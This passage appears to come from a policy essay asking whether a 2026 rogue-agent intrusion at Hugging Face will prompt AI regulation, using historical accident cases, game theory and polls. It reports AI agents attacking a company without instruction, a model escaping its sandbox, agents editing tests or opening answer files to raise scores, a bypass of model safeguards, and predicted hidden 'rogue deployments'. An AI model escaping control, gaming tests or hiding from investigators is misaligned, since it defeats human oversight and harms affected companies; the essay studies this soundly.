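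In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. That order allowed the agency to fine Cruise, because the company's first two reports omitted the required description of what happened after the crash. Officials can therefore use a reporting duty to punish a company for leaving out the worst part of an accident, if they find out. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

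A company needs advance permission from the federal government only if its car departs from federal safety standards, for example by having no steering wheel. Each manufacturer can normally sell up to 2,500 such cars a year, and in early 2026 a House committee was considering a bill to raise that limit. For other cars, federal officials still mostly act after something has gone wrong. On 28 January 2026, for example, NHTSA began examining a collision in which a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened its own investigation.

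On the five-step scale, the federal rules count as reporting duties, backed by NHTSA's power to order recalls, and California's count as licensing. California approved its rules for driverless permits in February 2018, a few weeks before the Uber crash, so neither accident could have prompted them.

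## When an accident ends self-regulation: the cases compared

The elixir poisoning of 1937 is the only accident described so far that led lawmakers to end self-governance. In four of the other cases, a public body could already refuse or stop the product. Uber in 2018 and OpenAI in 2026 mostly judged their own safety, as Massengill had done, but by 4 December 2026 neither accident had led the federal government to require approval.

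| Accident | Visible victims | Was the cause clear? | Was a bill ready? | Existing regulator | Political control | Repetition | Outcome on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Yes, within days | Yes, but without an approval rule | FDA, with no power to refuse a drug | Democrats held the White House and Congress | Many deaths from one product | Pre-deployment approval, with sale by default after 60 days |
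| Thalidomide, 1961 | Thousands of babies, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | FDA, with power to refuse a drug | Democrats held both | Many births in several countries | Stronger approval, with no sale by default |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | The owner and the manufacturer blamed each other | The regulator needed no new law | NRC, with licensing power | Democrats held both | A similar valve failure in 1977 | Licensing stayed; the industry added its own inspections |
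| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Only after the second crash | No; Congress had just extended delegation | FAA, with approval power | Republican president and Senate; Democratic House from 2019 | Two crashes in five months | Approval stayed, with tighter delegated certification |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Software, company and driver all contributed | A House bill, which died in the Senate | NHTSA, which acted after the fact | Republicans held both | No | No federal approval; a reporting duty came in 2021 |
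| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Yes, once officials saw the full video | California needed no new law | Two state agencies, with permits | Democrats governed California | Earlier collisions | Licensing stayed; one company lost its permits |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Several companies, but nobody hurt | Mostly, by late August | Several, but no agreed text | No federal AI regulator | Republicans held both; Democrats take Congress in January 2027 | Breaches at three other developers and in Australia | No step in federal law; a voluntary accord |

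### Conditions for approval and for renewed self-regulation

The two drug laws have the most in common. Each followed harm to many people from a cause that nobody seriously disputed. Each time, a reform bill was already before Congress, the FDA had just done its job well, and one party held the White House and both chambers. Congress added an approval requirement to Copeland's bill only after the deaths, so the bill did not need to contain the right remedy in advance. The AI drafts in circulation when OpenAI made its disclosure also lacked an approval requirement, and one could be added in the same way.

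Industries renewed their self-regulation after Three Mile Island and after the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died in either accident, and in both industries the companies employed most of the people who understood the technology. But only the utilities' self-regulation was backed by a government regulator. The 737 MAX crashes suggest that a company's own experts may keep a role in safety certification even after hundreds of deaths.

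Congress also had a practical advantage in 1938 that the table leaves out. Animal tests for poisons were cheap and their results were easy to judge, but there is still no agreed test for loss of control of an AI system.

Seven accidents cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, partly because some of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, FDA officials helped draft both drug bills, so having a bill ready depended partly on having a capable regulator. It is also early to judge the latest case. Roosevelt signed the 1938 Act about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths, and Congress passed the aircraft certification law 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. By 4 December, only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI named its models as the attackers, so Congress's inaction up to then is weak evidence that it will never act.

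### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect the attention of Congress, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition well, because an event can qualify by revealing a greater danger even if it does little damage itself.

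Birkland found that such events draw attention to a subject more reliably than they change the law, and that the result depends heavily on organised groups. Scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes used each one to press for better preparation. Hurricanes had few such advocates, and the hearings after them were mainly about relief for victims. Birkland's findings help explain the 1938 Act, for which FDA officials and women's organisations had campaigned for years. They also fit the hearings, bills and subpoenas that followed OpenAI's disclosure. They are less useful for predicting what a law will contain, because AI's critics and developers are both well organised and want different things.

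John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of timing in policymaking, draws on 247 interviews over four years with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport policy. Kingdon described three mostly independent processes: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political conditions change through elections or shifts in public mood. When the three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have long been pushing a proposal can attach it to the problem. Senator Kefauver's subcommittee did this in 1962, when it leaked the story of Frances Kelsey to help a stalled bill.

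On this account, the window for AI was only partly open in December 2026. The July intrusion had given lawmakers a problem to address, and they had proposals, but CityNews reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Trump could still veto whatever they agreed on. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws.

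Congress passed the 2020 Act under divided government, so the 737 MAX case counts against the view that reform needs one party in control. Kingdon's account is also too easy to fit to past cases, because a historian can judge whether the politics were favourable by whether a law passed. A forecast is a fairer test, and the account implies that another accident in 2027 would be unlikely to bring an approval law unless it changed Trump's mind or won over enough Republicans to override his veto.

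Kingdon also noticed that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the policy agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm something people already suspected, or follow similar events, as the second 737 MAX crash did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, made a similar point to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. He thought the intrusion might not prompt regulation on its own, but it came a few months after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed American officials with its ability to find security flaws.

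Fear of misuse led the federal government to restrict frontier models before the July accident, which complicates the idea that governments wait for accidents. In early June, Kahn and Forlini report, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version with safeguards for public use, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. Officials lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The government denied running a licensing regime, but for two weeks it had something close to a veto over one company's models.

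### Accidents that changed little

People remember the elixir partly because a law followed it. Dinitrophenol also killed people but is much less famous, and it produced no such law. Anyone who draws cases from well-known accidents will therefore overestimate how often accidents lead to laws, and the table has the same bias. A better estimate would start from a list of all serious accidents in an industry, whatever followed them, and count how many led to laws.

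AI has already had incidents that would belong on such a list. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several that drew little response in the months before July:

- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos had escaped from a sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction. The account was deep in a 244-page document.
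- On 1 July the security firm Sysdig reported what may be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

The essay's explanation is that how an incident is presented matters a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that the July incidents were important, whereas small security firms had reported most of the earlier ones. The Mythos escape supports this view best, because it also involved a model acting without instruction. But presentation was not the only difference, since Mythos only posted on public pages, while OpenAI's agents broke into a company that published its own evidence.

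The Mexican attack exposed far more people's records than the Hugging Face intrusion did, yet it drew less attention in Washington. Perhaps officials care more about a machine that acts by itself than about a criminal who uses one. Other possible reasons are that the victims were abroad or that no developer issued a prominent alert. One comparison is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

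### The dispute over AI warning shots

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the July incident was a major warning shot and might be the last clear one. In typical known cases from six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers to improve its score. In July, agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra judged that the July behavior was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

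She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within about six months, with copies of a model running secretly and persistently inside a developer's systems. She does not predict a takeover in that time. She worries that later agents could hide from human investigators, or that companies could cover up what they find, so a worse accident might be less visible than this one and governments that wait for clearer evidence might never get it.

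Cotra's estimate of the distance is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for it. She also accepts that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. Detection can also improve, as it had at OpenAI by September. Still, OpenAI's staff missed warnings before July, which supports her worry about more careful agents.

Some campaigners doubt that governments need a disaster to act on AI. They argue that politicians will take it seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives and power, as they did with nuclear weapons. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want nuclear disarmament after the Second World War but could not agree on the details.

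International agreements have needed even more favourable conditions than domestic laws. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments concluded two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Radioactive fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had the experts and lawyers to draft the texts. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating, and the same agency was available, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases.

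AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the causes of AI harm are harder to trace than fallout. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal did cause harm across a border, but Australia has so far responded with inquiries and plans for its own law. A modest response can still matter later. No treaty followed Three Mile Island, but after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators set up an international association modelled on INPO. Similarly, a later AI law could build on the auditors promised in the White House accord, if their methods prove sound.

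### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow a race

A more pessimistic argument comes from game theory. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that warning shots will fail to deter a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human intellectual task. The model has two players, such as the United States and China. Whoever deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The argument runs as follows:

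1. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the leader's investment and π the probability that the AGI is safe. S is the follower's share of the prize, and D is what a catastrophe costs each player.
2. The leader can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. This is its share of the prize, minus the expected cost of a catastrophe and the investment.
3. The follower can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. It invests nothing, but suffers the catastrophe all the same.
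4. A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D is in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe no longer matters.
5. Leading is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π). This threshold does rise with D.

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. Suppose that V is 20, I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. If D is ten times larger, the payoffs are −194 and −200, and leading is still better by 6. An accident would therefore not change either player's choice if it only convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

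The result depends on the strong assumptions that both players face the same odds of safety, that they suffer equally from a catastrophe, and that the follower gets almost nothing. Tan acknowledges that real players may face different losses and leaves that case for later work.

The main objection is that both players get zero in the example if neither deploys, which is better than either −14 or −20. Racing makes sense only for a player who expects the other to deploy anyway. In a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started racing, while the cancellation applies to a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything could convince each player that the other will wait. A warning shot might help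 do that if it led to a verified agreement or an approval law that covered both.

Under the formula in step 4, a warning shot could also work directly, by teaching developers that their models are less safe than they believed, which lowers π. If π falls to 0.4 in the example, the leader expects −62 and the follower −60, so each would rather wait. But the effect disappears if the prize is large enough. With V at 200, leading is again much better, and people who race for AGI tend to think the prize is enormous.

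Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a liability that only the leader pays, so it does not cancel out when leading is compared with following. In the original example, a penalty of more than 30 for deploying an unsafe AGI would make following the better choice. Developers would have to post the money in advance and would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification. The other is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of a quarter of it, the payoffs would be −18 for the leader and −16 for the follower, so neither developer would want to lead.

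The cancellation is a weaker guide to an accident on the scale of Hugging Face, because that accident did not hurt all developers equally. OpenAI had to pause valuable work and now faces a lawsuit that its competitors do not. The risk of such losses gives a developer some reason to be careful, though probably not enough to give up a race it thinks it can win.

### Public opinion since July

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, but they wanted it long before OpenAI's agents broke out. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey of 1,001 people, conducted from 18 to 21 July 2023 and commissioned by a think tank that favours caution. Of those surveyed, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do so and 14% opposed one. The survey also found that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

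Two national polls in September 2026 came closer to the subject of the July accident. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and asked separately about models that act on their own to harm people and about people who use models to harm others. After two months of news about rogue agents, most respondents worried about models acting on their own, but even more of them worried about misuse by people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

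The second poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, ending the day before the White House accord. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. AP-NORC also found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

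An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October included the question closest to the intrusion itself. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems". But that phrase covers both a criminal using a model and a model acting without anyone's direction. In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

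The November elections are harder to interpret, because pollsters and voters often treated AI and data centres as one subject. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls. In an October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% named them as the most important issue facing the country. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who put AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. These figures can all be right, since a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. Buchanan's respondents also listed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

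None of these election answers can isolate the effect of the accident. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill and a voter who fears rogue agents would both tell an exit pollster that AI data centres mattered. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. The reasons respondents gave in their own words suggest that the first kind of concern is more common. The environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15% and utility costs by 10%, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Those 13% may have been thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than rogue agents.

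Comparing polls over time does not solve the problem either. The 72% who preferred a slowdown in 2023 and the 64% who said AI was moving too fast in 2026 answered different questions from different pollsters. To measure the effect of the accident, a pollster could have asked the same question in June and again in August, or described the intrusion to a random half of the sample and compared the answers. None of these polls used either method. The source of public concern matters for lawmakers too, because they can respond to anger about electricity bills by limiting data centres and still leave developers to decide when a model is safe.
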